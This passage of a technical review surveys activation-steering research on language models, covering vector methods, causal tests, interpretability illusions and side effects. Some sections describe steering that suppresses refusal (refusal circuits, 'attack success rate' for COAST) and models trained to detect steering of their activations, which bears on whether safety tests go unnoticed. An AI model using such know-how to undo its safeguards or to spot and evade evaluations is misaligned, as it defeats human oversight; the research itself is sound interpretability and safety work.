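AxBench probably underestimates how well difference in means works. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept, while the Gemma model being tested wrote those without it. The two sets also answered different instructions, so the average difference between them reflects authorship and subject as well as the concept. Wu and colleagues also averaged over all tokens of texts whose instructions didn't ask for the concept, which resembles the weakest source that Ye and colleagues tested. Better pairs and token positions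 might narrow the gap with the learned edit.

### Selecting better latents

The low score for latents may partly reflect poor labels. AxBench steered with the latent whose automated label matched the concept, and such labels mostly describe what activates a latent rather than what it causes. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the latent that best detected the concept in their training texts, the score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

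Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They did this in four steps:

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a latent is active.
2. Find the tags that this share predicts best, using only tags with at least 50 posts.
3. Discard latents that score poorly on a separate estimate of their effect on the output.
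4. Keep the 50 best matches of latent and tag for each site.

They clamped these latents in Gemma-2-9B and scored the results as in AxBench. On several sites, the latents scored nearly as high as AxBench's low-rank adapters and far higher than the latents AxBench tested, but prompting still did better.

Better selection explains part of the improvement. Even with their original automated labels, the selected latents steered better than random ones. Skipping step 3 made little difference, so most of the benefit came from matching latents to tags.

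But the results aren't directly comparable with those for adapters. Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers and sparser autoencoders, and they didn't train adapters for the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on AxBench's labels, which suggests the tags were easier concepts. Most importantly, AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a method can steer towards it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches among many latents and tags. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good latent for it.

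### When to use prompting or fine-tuning instead

Prompting is the better first choice when a chat model can follow a written description of the desired behaviour. It doesn't require access to activations or a search for the right layer and strength, and it works well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as a controlled form of damage, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

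Fine-tuning is better when the behaviour is hard to describe but easy to show in examples, or when the model must respond differently to different inputs in ways one fixed vector can't produce. With only 72 examples per concept, it also did better than difference in means and latents in AxBench. But fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour, and it is easy to undo only if the developer kept the original weights or trained a separate adapter.

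Steering is most useful for adjusting a behaviour gradually, switching it on and off without storing another model, or testing whether a direction causes the behaviour. For a practical application, the steered model should at least beat a well-written prompt on the same test.

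## Tracing how a steering vector acts inside the model

When a steering vector changes a model's answer, it may have changed a value that the model was computing with. It may also have pushed the later layers towards the same answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. As with dictionary features, each claim about a steering vector needs its own test:

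| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The vector changes the output. | Run the same prompts with and without it. | The intended output becomes more likely. |
| The change depends on the vector's direction. | Add other vectors of the same length, such as random ones and vectors for other tasks. | They have much less effect. |
| Later layers compute with the edited value as they normally would. | Edit a stored value, then vary the next step of the task. | Each time, the model gives the result that the edited value and the new step require. |

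The backtracking direction had a larger effect than vectors from other kinds of sentences. This supports the claim about direction but does not settle the last claim.

### Editing a value that the model computes with

Testing the last claim requires knowing in advance what should follow from an edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task in which the model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. In one version, called D8, the moves follow the same rules as turning and flipping a square card, which has eight positions, four rotations for each face.

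Each written state has a visible part and a hidden bit. The visible part records whether the numbers of quarter turns and flips so far are each odd or even, so the order of the moves doesn't affect it. Two positions half a turn apart have the same visible part and differ only in the hidden bit. The hidden bit depends on the order of the moves, because a quarter turn followed by a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where a flip followed by a quarter turn would.

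Suppose the card is one quarter turn clockwise from its starting position. Changing only the hidden bit puts it at three quarter turns instead. The correct next state then depends on both the edit and the next move:

| Next move | From the original state | From the edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn clockwise | Half a turn from the start | Starting position |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | Starting position | Half a turn from the start |

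If the model computes with the edited value, its answer should switch when the move changes, whereas an edit that only made a particular answer more likely would do so for every move.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write every intermediate state. They averaged the activations for each state and used the differences between states with opposite hidden bits to find a 16-dimensional subspace. To edit the bit without changing the text, they took the difference between the two states' averages within this subspace and added it in layer 12, at the token where the bit appeared.

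The model's next hidden bit matched the edited state in 91% of cases in the card version and 80% in the other version, Q8, where two flips amount to half a turn instead of cancelling out. Control edits of the same rank, in a random subspace or outside the chosen one, produced a match in only about 2% of cases. But edits of the same rank can differ in length, so the tests that varied the next step are stronger evidence.

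In one of these, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the move. The model gave the correct result for the actual move more often than the result for a different move, by 68 percentage points in D8 and 57 in Q8. In another, they copied in an activation from a real occurrence of the edited state, choosing cases where the hidden bit that came next in the original text was the opposite of the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 90% of cases in D8 and 80% in Q8, so it wasn't just repeating the original continuation.

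When Shih and colleagues edited the bit, the unmodified model and a model fine-tuned only on final answers stayed at chance. A probe could read the bit perfectly at the edited token in both models, because the token was the bit itself. All the models had the information, but only the one trained to write intermediate states used it as the computation required. The result also held in Mistral-7B, where 93–94% of predictions matched the edited state.

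This is an easy case for editing because the hidden bit is a letter in the model's own notes, and the edit resembles changing that letter after the model has written it. The effect was weaker in Q8 when the model generated its own notes instead of receiving correct ones. With self-generated notes, 66% of next states followed the edit in Q8, below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance, compared with 90% in D8. These figures cover only notes that were correct up to the edit (46% in Q8 and 77% in D8).

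The edit needed only one dimension in Q8 and two in D8 to reach its full effect, but the computation that used the bit could involve many components. In Q8, a single attention connection in layer 22 carried the bit to where the model predicted the next bit, and removing that connection eliminated 94% of the preference for the edited result. In D8, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the preference, and removing four together eliminated 69%.

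### Function vectors on the same task

A function vector is a steering vector built from the outputs of attention heads. Researchers run a model on prompts with correct examples of a task and average each head's output. They then insert each average while the model runs on another prompt, usually one with scrambled examples, and combine the averages that most improve its answers. For the Q8 task, Shih and colleagues built such vectors from five heads, using the model's normal state-tracking text, and added them at the same token and layer as the bit edit.

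On new examples, steering gave the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the bit edit's 80%, but it changed the activations quite differently. The steering change was about 2.19 times as long as the bit edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.254. Only 6% to 13% of the function vectors' squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

The two changes still overlap more than chance would predict, since a random vector would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in 16 of the model's 3,584 dimensions. A vector that is 2.19 times as long as the bit edit and has a cosine of 0.254 with it moves the activation about 56% as far in the edit's direction as the edit itself does (2.19 × 0.254). Steering could therefore work partly through the stored bit, even though most of the change it makes is different. Steering with the vector after removing the part it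 shares with the bit edit would help to settle this. Shih and colleagues also say that later layers may convert the vector into the bit's usual representation, or that the model may store the state somewhere else as well.

### Comparing a vector with the natural change

This full test isn't possible for most behaviours, because they have no stored value with a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker one. If steering recreates an activation that the model normally produces for a task, copying that activation into the run should also work, and the steering vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural change.

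They tested this with function vectors on two tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a question. The correct version paired each example word with its answer, such as "dog" with "perro", and the shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words. All interventions started from the shuffled version and changed activations at the last token.

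An intervention's score was how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, divided by the increase from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. Copying in these activations made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
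| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
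| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At that median size, they had almost no effect, and copying the correct prompt's activation into one layer also had almost none. In these two settings, steering evidently didn't work by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces at that layer.

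This doesn't rule out a normal representation of the task elsewhere. The copy replaced only the last token's activation, so later layers could still attend to the scrambled examples at the earlier tokens. It was also made at the eighth or ninth layer of each model, before the layers containing the heads that supplied the vectors. The correct prompt may not have produced a representation of the task by then, in which case copying its activation would fail regardless of how steering works. Copying the activation after those heads would be a fairer test.

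In Llama, the effect depended on the vector's direction, since none of the comparison vectors had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, another task's function vector worked at least as well as the one for the task being tested. A random vector had a weaker effect in Qwen, so a study that used it as the only comparison might have concluded that the function vector was specific to its task.

Shih and colleagues chose one combination of task, layer and strength for each model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often effective vectors are this large. They also don't show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen, because the tasks and the relative sizes of the vectors differed too.

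Two further experiments, covering more tasks, narrowed down what the vectors do. In one, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. Its effect disappeared unless they waited until about layer 22 in Qwen or 18 in Llama to subtract it, and by then unrelated vectors had also begun to affect the answer. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived earlier subtraction.

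In the other test, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers then swapped the labels. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with it. The vectors therefore weren't simply promoting whatever answer the prompt defined as correct.

Function vectors can also have different visible effects on intermediate layers in different models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied them on 12 tasks in six models using the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's final matrix to show which words it would make most likely. In Mistral, steering could make the right answer much easier to read from intermediate layers. Steering was equally successful in Llama and Gemma but hardly changed these readings. The logit lens detects only information that is already in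 the form the final matrix uses, so an unchanged reading doesn't mean that the vector had no effect on those layers.

### When patching uses a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already found that an artificial edit can have an effect where a natural activation has none. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* studied subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions.

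Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and unit h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every ordinary input, so only h₃ passes information from the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the model on x = 1 and patches in activations from a run with x = 5. Patching h₃ gives h = (1, 0, 5), so y = 5. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ raises each of them by 2, which gives h = (3, 2, 1) and y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is the same, but the second patch changed it through h₂, which ordinary inputs never activate. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h₂ dormant, and they call the patch's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

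To find out whether this happens in a real model, they trained directions in GPT-2 small to carry the order of the two names in the indirect-object task. One direction was in the feed-forward neurons of layer 8, the other in the residual stream after that layer. They then measured how much each patch reduced the logit gap between the right and the wrong name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average, as intended:

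| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the query weights of the three main mover heads, because every direction in the stream affects at least one later component.

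Patching a single direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer didn't change the output in the intended way. Most of the single direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself, like h₁ in the small network. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the feed-forward neurons after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A successful patch along a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the layer normally carries the information.

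The same problem may affect attempts to locate facts in a model. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers that changed an answer such as "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. They also showed that an intervention of this kind can often approximate a well-known method for editing facts, which makes a rank-one change to a feed-forward layer's weights. This could explain earlier findings that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

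#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the results are simply facts about how networks represent information. Some of them helped develop the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions.

Their main objection is that the removal test also rejects directions that carry the signal. In the small network, raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction has no effect on the output. With that part removed, patching h₃ from the run with x = 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. By this test, h₃ would be an illusion too. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal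 direction take the role of h₃.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that there was an effect to explain in GPT-2's feed-forward layer. The patch that closed 47% of the logit gap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find relevant structure. A model that gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong one 0.495 can lose half of its logit gap without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit gap because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components that each closed half of the gap would together change the answer.

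The factual-recall experiment is more open to criticism. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only make the model produce one particular answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentences.

The whole-layer patch seems to me the best evidence in this dispute. Unlike the removal test, it doesn't depend on how researchers divide up a direction, and it shows that the feed-forward layer's natural activations lack the trained direction's effect. The layer could still carry the information in two directions that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in as many layers as their results would require. The two groups also agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching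 in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the feed-forward layer.

Steering vectors usually act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer such problems. All information at a token position passes through the stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. But a steering vector can add values that no prompt produces, so a large vector could activate a dormant direction even when no ignored direction is involved. Shih and colleagues' comparison with natural activations is a useful check for this.

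### Which connections carry the effect

Researchers can trace a vector's effect by comparing a steered run with an unsteered run on the same text. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for vectors that affect how often a chat model refuses requests:

1. Generate an answer with the vector and another without it.
2. Run the model on one of these texts in both conditions.
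3. At each token where the two runs predict different next words, estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference. They used EAP-IG, the gradient method that Li and Subramani also used.
4. Keep the most important connections, set the rest to their unsteered values, and measure how much of the effect on the logits remains.

Between 8% and 11% of the connections from the steered layer onwards were enough to keep 85% of the steering vector's effect in Gemma 2 2B (900 of 8,790 connections), Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The other connections had almost no effect.

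Cheng and colleagues then compared vectors built by difference in means with two kinds of trained vector, all added at the same layer. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Overlap here is the share of the smaller circuit that also belongs to the larger one, so 90% overlap between circuits of equal size corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.82. A circuit found with one vector also accounted for most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size accounted for less than 10%.

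Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore work through the same connections. But all of these vectors targeted refusal, so the study doesn't show that the circuit is specific to refusal. A vector for an unrelated behaviour might use many of the same connections, since Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between circuits for different tasks. Comparing the circuits of vectors for two unrelated behaviours at the same layer would show how much of the overlap comes from the layer alone.

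#### Why attention patterns can matter so little

A steering vector could change which tokens attention heads attend to or what they copy from those tokens. To separate the two effects, Cheng and colleagues froze every head's attention weights at their unsteered values and let the vector affect the rest of the model. This reduced the success rate of steering by an average of 8.83 percentage points. When they instead froze what the heads copy, the success rate fell by 64 points.

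The arithmetic of attention makes this less surprising. If a head gives weight a_j to position j and its output-value part is the matrix W, adding the vector αs at every position changes its output to

Σ a_j (h_j + αs)W = Σ a_j h_j W + αsW

because the weights a_j sum to one. The extra term, αsW, is the same wherever the head attends. Normalisation before the head changes its size but hardly affects the argument. A vector added at every token can therefore act through a head's output without changing its attention pattern, and each head transforms the vector in its own way.

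This explanation depends on adding the vector at every position. When Wang, Engels and colleagues added their trigger vector only at the last token of the prompt, it worked by changing what that token attended to. Also, freezing attention caused only a small loss on average, but in Llama the loss reached 15 points on one of the two test sets.

### Vectors trained to improve reasoning

A steering vector can act through a much simpler route than the resulting behaviour suggests. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one vector at a time, each for a different layer.

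In Qwen, adding a vector to only the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one on six maths tests. No later layer could process this vector, so it could only raise or lower the scores of particular words. It mainly raised the score of "To", mostly at the start of the answer.

Sinii and colleagues then added "To" to the end of each prompt as the first word of the response, without steering the model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75% of the gain from the vector and roughly two-fifths of the gain from full training. In Llama, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect and mainly made "Step" more likely. When the model always chose the most probable next word, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, possibly because the vector also affects every later word.

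The vector in the second-to-last layer affected more than the opening word. In Qwen, it also favoured words about calculation and symbols that begin Python comments. To trace how it acted, Sinii and colleagues let it bypass parts of the last layer. The vector kept over half of its benefit when it bypassed attention, and a vector trained from the start to enter after attention did just as well. The benefit therefore came mainly from the feed-forward part and the final matrix. In Llama, about 70% of the benefit remained when the vector bypassed attention, and no single attention head accounted for the rest.

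The shift in activations caused by a steering vector in an earlier layer changed as it passed through the model. One layer later, the shift still pointed in nearly the same direction at every token, with an average cosine of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. In later layers, it varied more between tokens and was almost at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers. By the end of Qwen, vectors from all layers except the last had produced similar average shifts, with cosines of at least 0.75 to one another. Comparing only the vectors would not have revealed this similarity. The last-layer vector's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

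Vectors trained for all layers together sometimes worked in related models. Vectors from the Llama base model gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base model only 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 34% of the gain that model got from its own vectors. Transfer therefore has to be tested for each pair of models and in each direction.

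### Models that report being steered

Some models can learn to report that a researcher has added a vector to their activations. *Steering Awareness* traced how this works in a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Ablating small groups of attention heads hardly affected the reports, so no small set of heads was necessary for them.

The researchers predicted how a vector added around layer 28 would change the activations at layer 41, then added the predicted change at layer 41. The probability that the model reported steering was 0.503, about the same as after normal steering. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, hardly more than the 0.309 for random noise of the same length. The layers in between must therefore have transformed the vector into something that the later layers could use. The high probability for noise also shows that the model was partly responding to disturbance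 in general.

The model had a similar transformation before fine-tuning, but the change predicted from the original model didn't trigger reports in the fine-tuned model. The paper concludes that fine-tuning redirected an existing pathway towards detection instead of building a new one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a vector trained to help a model notice concepts that researchers had inserted into its activations. The logit lens showed that, in layers 33 to 36, the vector strongly favoured the answer "YES". The paper suggests that this improves detection by counteracting features that normally make the model answer "No". But a general preference for "yes" would also cause more false alarms when nothing had been inserted, so the detection rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate.

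## Measuring the reliability and side effects of steering

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs, have the opposite of the intended effect on some, or damage unmeasured behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a result from the November 2025 *Circuits Updates* that leaves these possibilities open. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompts included harmful intent. Steering against a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. The update reports no broad test of other behaviour, so the intervention's other effects are unknown.

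A fuller evaluation has six steps:

1. Write down in advance which behaviours should change and which should stay the same, and set aside separate test prompts for both.
2. Steer at a range of strengths, including zero and negative ones.
3. Record the change on every input. Report the average, the spread and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.
4. At each strength, test general ability and the behaviours that should stay the same.
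5. Repeat the test with random vectors of equal length and with a vector for an unrelated behaviour.
6. Compare methods at strengths that have the same effect on the target behaviour. Otherwise, a method that barely steers will look safe.

General ability and off-target behaviour need separate tests. AxBench, for example, scores fluency and instruction following but doesn't measure whether unrelated concepts appear. Comparing a steering edit with other edits also matters, because some damage comes from editing activations at all. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) steered refusal with sparse-autoencoder latents and found that performance on unrelated tests fell whichever latents they edited.

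### Inputs that move the wrong way

For a two-choice question, let y⁺ be the answer that shows the target behaviour and y⁻ the other answer. The model's preference for the behaviour is

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

The effect of steering on an input is m with the vector minus m without it. Suppose the effects on five inputs are 4, 3, 2, −1 and −3. The average is positive (1), even though two of the five inputs (40%) moved the wrong way. A vector with no connection to the behaviour should move about half of the inputs each way, so that 40% should be compared with roughly 50%. Counting changed answers is also useful, because a negative effect doesn't always change the answer.

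Another measure is the slope of a line fitted to the average m at several strengths. It shows whether the behaviour responds steadily to steering, but averaging over inputs hides reversals on individual inputs.

Tan and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat and showed that such reversals are common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarises their main findings. Steering shifted behaviour in the wrong direction on a significant share of inputs, partly because the models were biased towards particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other. Changing the instructions in the prompt weakened the effect. Vectors carried over best when the model already showed the target behaviour without steering.

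### Predicting reliability from the training pairs

Braun looked for signs of unreliability in the activations used to build a vector. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The table compares the two pairs from the earlier example about formal tone with two invented pairs that disagree:

| Differences | Steering vector (their average) | Cosines with the vector | Agreement |
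|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0) | (3, −1, 0) | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.97 |
| (4, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 and 0 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the vector is at right angles to one of the differences it was computed from, so adding it does not move that input in the direction that separated the input's positive and negative examples.

When the differences disagree, they partly cancel, which also makes the vector shorter. The average length of the differences is 1.02 times the vector's length in the first row and 2.41 times in the second. This ratio is a quick way to check for disagreement without computing cosines.

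Braun tested the measure on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, he built a steering vector from 250 pairs in layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Sets with higher agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable sets, the pairs' differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector.

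The link between agreement and effect size may partly reflect the vectors' lengths. Braun added each vector at a strength of 1 without rescaling it, and agreement makes a vector longer, so behaviours with high agreement were also steered more strongly. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would separate the effect of agreement from that of length. Length is less likely to explain the result for the share of reversed inputs, since there is no obvious reason a longer vector would reverse fewer of them.

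Using few pairs also inflates agreement, because every difference contributes to the average it is compared with. For mutually perpendicular differences of equal length, agreement is 0.71 with two differences and 0.06 with 250. In most of Braun's sets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, so a few hundred pairs are usually enough for a stable estimate.

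A second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun divided the distance between the two groups' averages by their typical spread and found that steering was more reliable where this number was high. In the least steerable sets, the groups overlapped heavily along the vector, although a trained classifier could still separate them completely. That separation means little, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

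Rewriting the training prompts may not make an unreliable steering vector reliable. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them. He concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model on questions with one-token answers, so agreement is better used to flag doubtful vectors than to approve good ones.

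### Why overlapping features cause side effects

If a steering vector v and another feature's direction f both have length 1, adding αv changes the reading of that feature by

α(v · f)

Small changes in many other features can add up to a large total. If 100,000 feature directions are spread evenly through 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap with v is about 1/64. But the squared overlaps add up to 100,000/4,096, or about 24, so the total squared change in the other features is about 24 times the squared change in the target. Many of these changes are too small to cross the thresholds of later neurons, but more of them cross as steering gets stronger.

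In practice, related features cluster, so a steering vector that points into a cluster substantially changes many features at once. Two vectors of the same length can therefore cause very different amounts of damage.

### Reducing collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use this unevenness to look for a less harmful change. Their method, COAST, first scales the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. It then looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen cosine α with the target. Among all such activations, it picks the one that minimises

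(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ determines how heavily a change in each direction is penalized. If Σ is the average of ffᵀ over all the other features, the expression equals the average squared change in their readings. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST estimates Σ from the average of hhᵀ over activations on ordinary text. The penalty is then larger for changes in directions along which activations are usually large.

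A small example shows how this changes the result. Let h = (0, 0, 1), d = (1, 0, 0) and α = 0.6, and suppose that the first two coordinates tend to rise together:

Σ = [[1, 0.8, 0], [0.8, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

The shortest rotation towards the target gives x = (0.6, 0, 0.8), with a penalty of 0.40. The solution with the lowest penalty, 0.23, is about (0.6, −0.35, 0.72). It moves the activation further overall, but lowering the second coordinate offsets part of the effect of raising the first, so the reading of a feature along (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes by 0.18 instead of 0.42.

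In a real model, COAST finds the solution by taking small steps that reduce the penalty while keeping the length and the cosine fixed, and then restores the activation's original length. If changes in every direction are penalized equally, the result is the same as the shortest rotation.

In Gemma-2-9B-IT, ordinary vector addition reached a success rate of 30–40% but lowered performance on other tasks by 10–20%. Angular steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane, preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST improved the attack success rate by up to 30% over angular steering, and improved accuracy by up to 20% over vector addition at the same attack success rate. It added 0.9% to 4% overhead to running the model.

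They also found that accuracy fell as their measure of collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This supports the measure, but stronger steering generally increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so the length of the change alone might predict accuracy nearly as well. Comparing changes of equal length would be more convincing.

The choice of Σ also determines what COAST protects. An important but rare feature, such as one for a medical emergency, contributes little to an average over ordinary text. The framework lets users give such features more weight, but only if they can identify them.

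### Activations outside the normal range

Steering can also produce activations unlike any that occurred during the model's training. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models generate an image by gradually removing noise, and the study tested four autoencoders for erasing objects, such as horses, from the generated images. The standard approach is to find latents that respond to the object, then push them to negative values or subtract their directions from the activations. Weak edits left the object visible, and strong ones damaged the image.

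They compared this with a method that uses the latents only as detectors:

1. Flag every patch of the image where a latent for the object is more active than its average.
2. Flag the neighbouring patches too.
3. Replace the activation at each flagged patch with one from a random unflagged patch of the same image.

An image-reading model then judged which pictures contained artefacts. It found them in 2% of unedited images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the first three autoencoders in the table used, and in 1% of those from SDXL Turbo:

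| Autoencoder | Edited activations outside the normal range of lengths | Artefacts after editing latents | Artefacts after replacing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

The detectors clearly found the right places, so poor detection can't explain most of the damage. Cassano and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the unusual activations, but the share of activations outside the normal range predicts the amount of damage poorly. Nearly all of G-SAE's edited activations were outside that range, yet it had the lowest artefact rate of the four. Replacing patches also doesn't guarantee a normal input to the next layer, because each activation is normal by itself but may be in the wrong place.

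An artefact rate also has to be read alongside the success rate. In SDXL Turbo, a classifier still recognised the object in about 86% of images with either method, so the low artefact rate of 8% came with almost no erasure. With SAeUron, the two methods erased objects about equally well (87% and 85%), so the fall in artefacts from 57% to 16.3% is more meaningful. The improvement varied by object, with artefacts falling from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs.

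Cassano and colleagues also checked the automated judge against 18 people on a set of 150 images:

| Judge | Unedited | SAEmnesia latents edited | Patches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 0.0% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Image-reading model | 10.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |

People and the model ranked the methods the same way, but the model missed more than half of the damage that people saw after latent editing. An automated score can therefore be good enough to compare two methods and still badly understate the damage from one of them.

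A model may still be able to draw an object that appears erased in ordinary tests. When Cassano and colleagues searched for short prefixes that would bring the objects back, SAeUron's erasure rate fell from 84.6% to 28.3% with patch replacement and from 83.7% to 34.2% with latent editing.

### Age and pathology in brain recordings

Some properties may be impossible to steer separately with the available latents. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on three models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. Shi and colleagues describe how the study tested for off-target effects:

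1. Rank the latents by how closely they align with the direction for a clinical property, such as an abnormal recording.
2. Clamp a growing share of them to their average values in the target group, such as normal recordings.
3. After each increase, measure how well one fixed probe can still read the target property and how well others can read properties that should stay the same.
4. Add up the gap between the two over the whole range, and subtract the gap expected from clamping random latents.

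The subtraction matters because clamping enough latents will destroy almost any information. A selective edit should make the target property unreadable well before it does the same to the others. The edits were selective for some properties, but age and pathology were coupled so closely that neither could be suppressed without the other.

This could happen because the model represents both with the same features, or because the autoencoder merged features that the model keeps apart. It could also come from the training data, if older patients had abnormal recordings more often. Testing the edit on young patients with abnormal recordings and old patients with normal ones would help distinguish these explanations. The test also relies on probes, so it measures what information remains in the activations, not how a clinical prediction would change.

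Whatever the cause, an edit meant to remove the influence of age could also remove signs of disease, and the edit would still pass a test that measured only age.

### Models that detect steering

Researchers sometimes steer a model to see how it would behave under different internal conditions, for example in safety tests. They usually assume that the model can't detect changes to its activations. *Steering Awareness* shows that training can enable a model to detect them.

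The researchers fine-tuned seven chat models with low-rank adapters on 500 concepts. In most training examples, they added a concept's vector to the activations, and the model had to report the injection and name the concept. In the rest, they added random noise of the same length or nothing. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven reported an injection when there wasn't one. Before fine-tuning, detection rates were between 0% and 8.1%.

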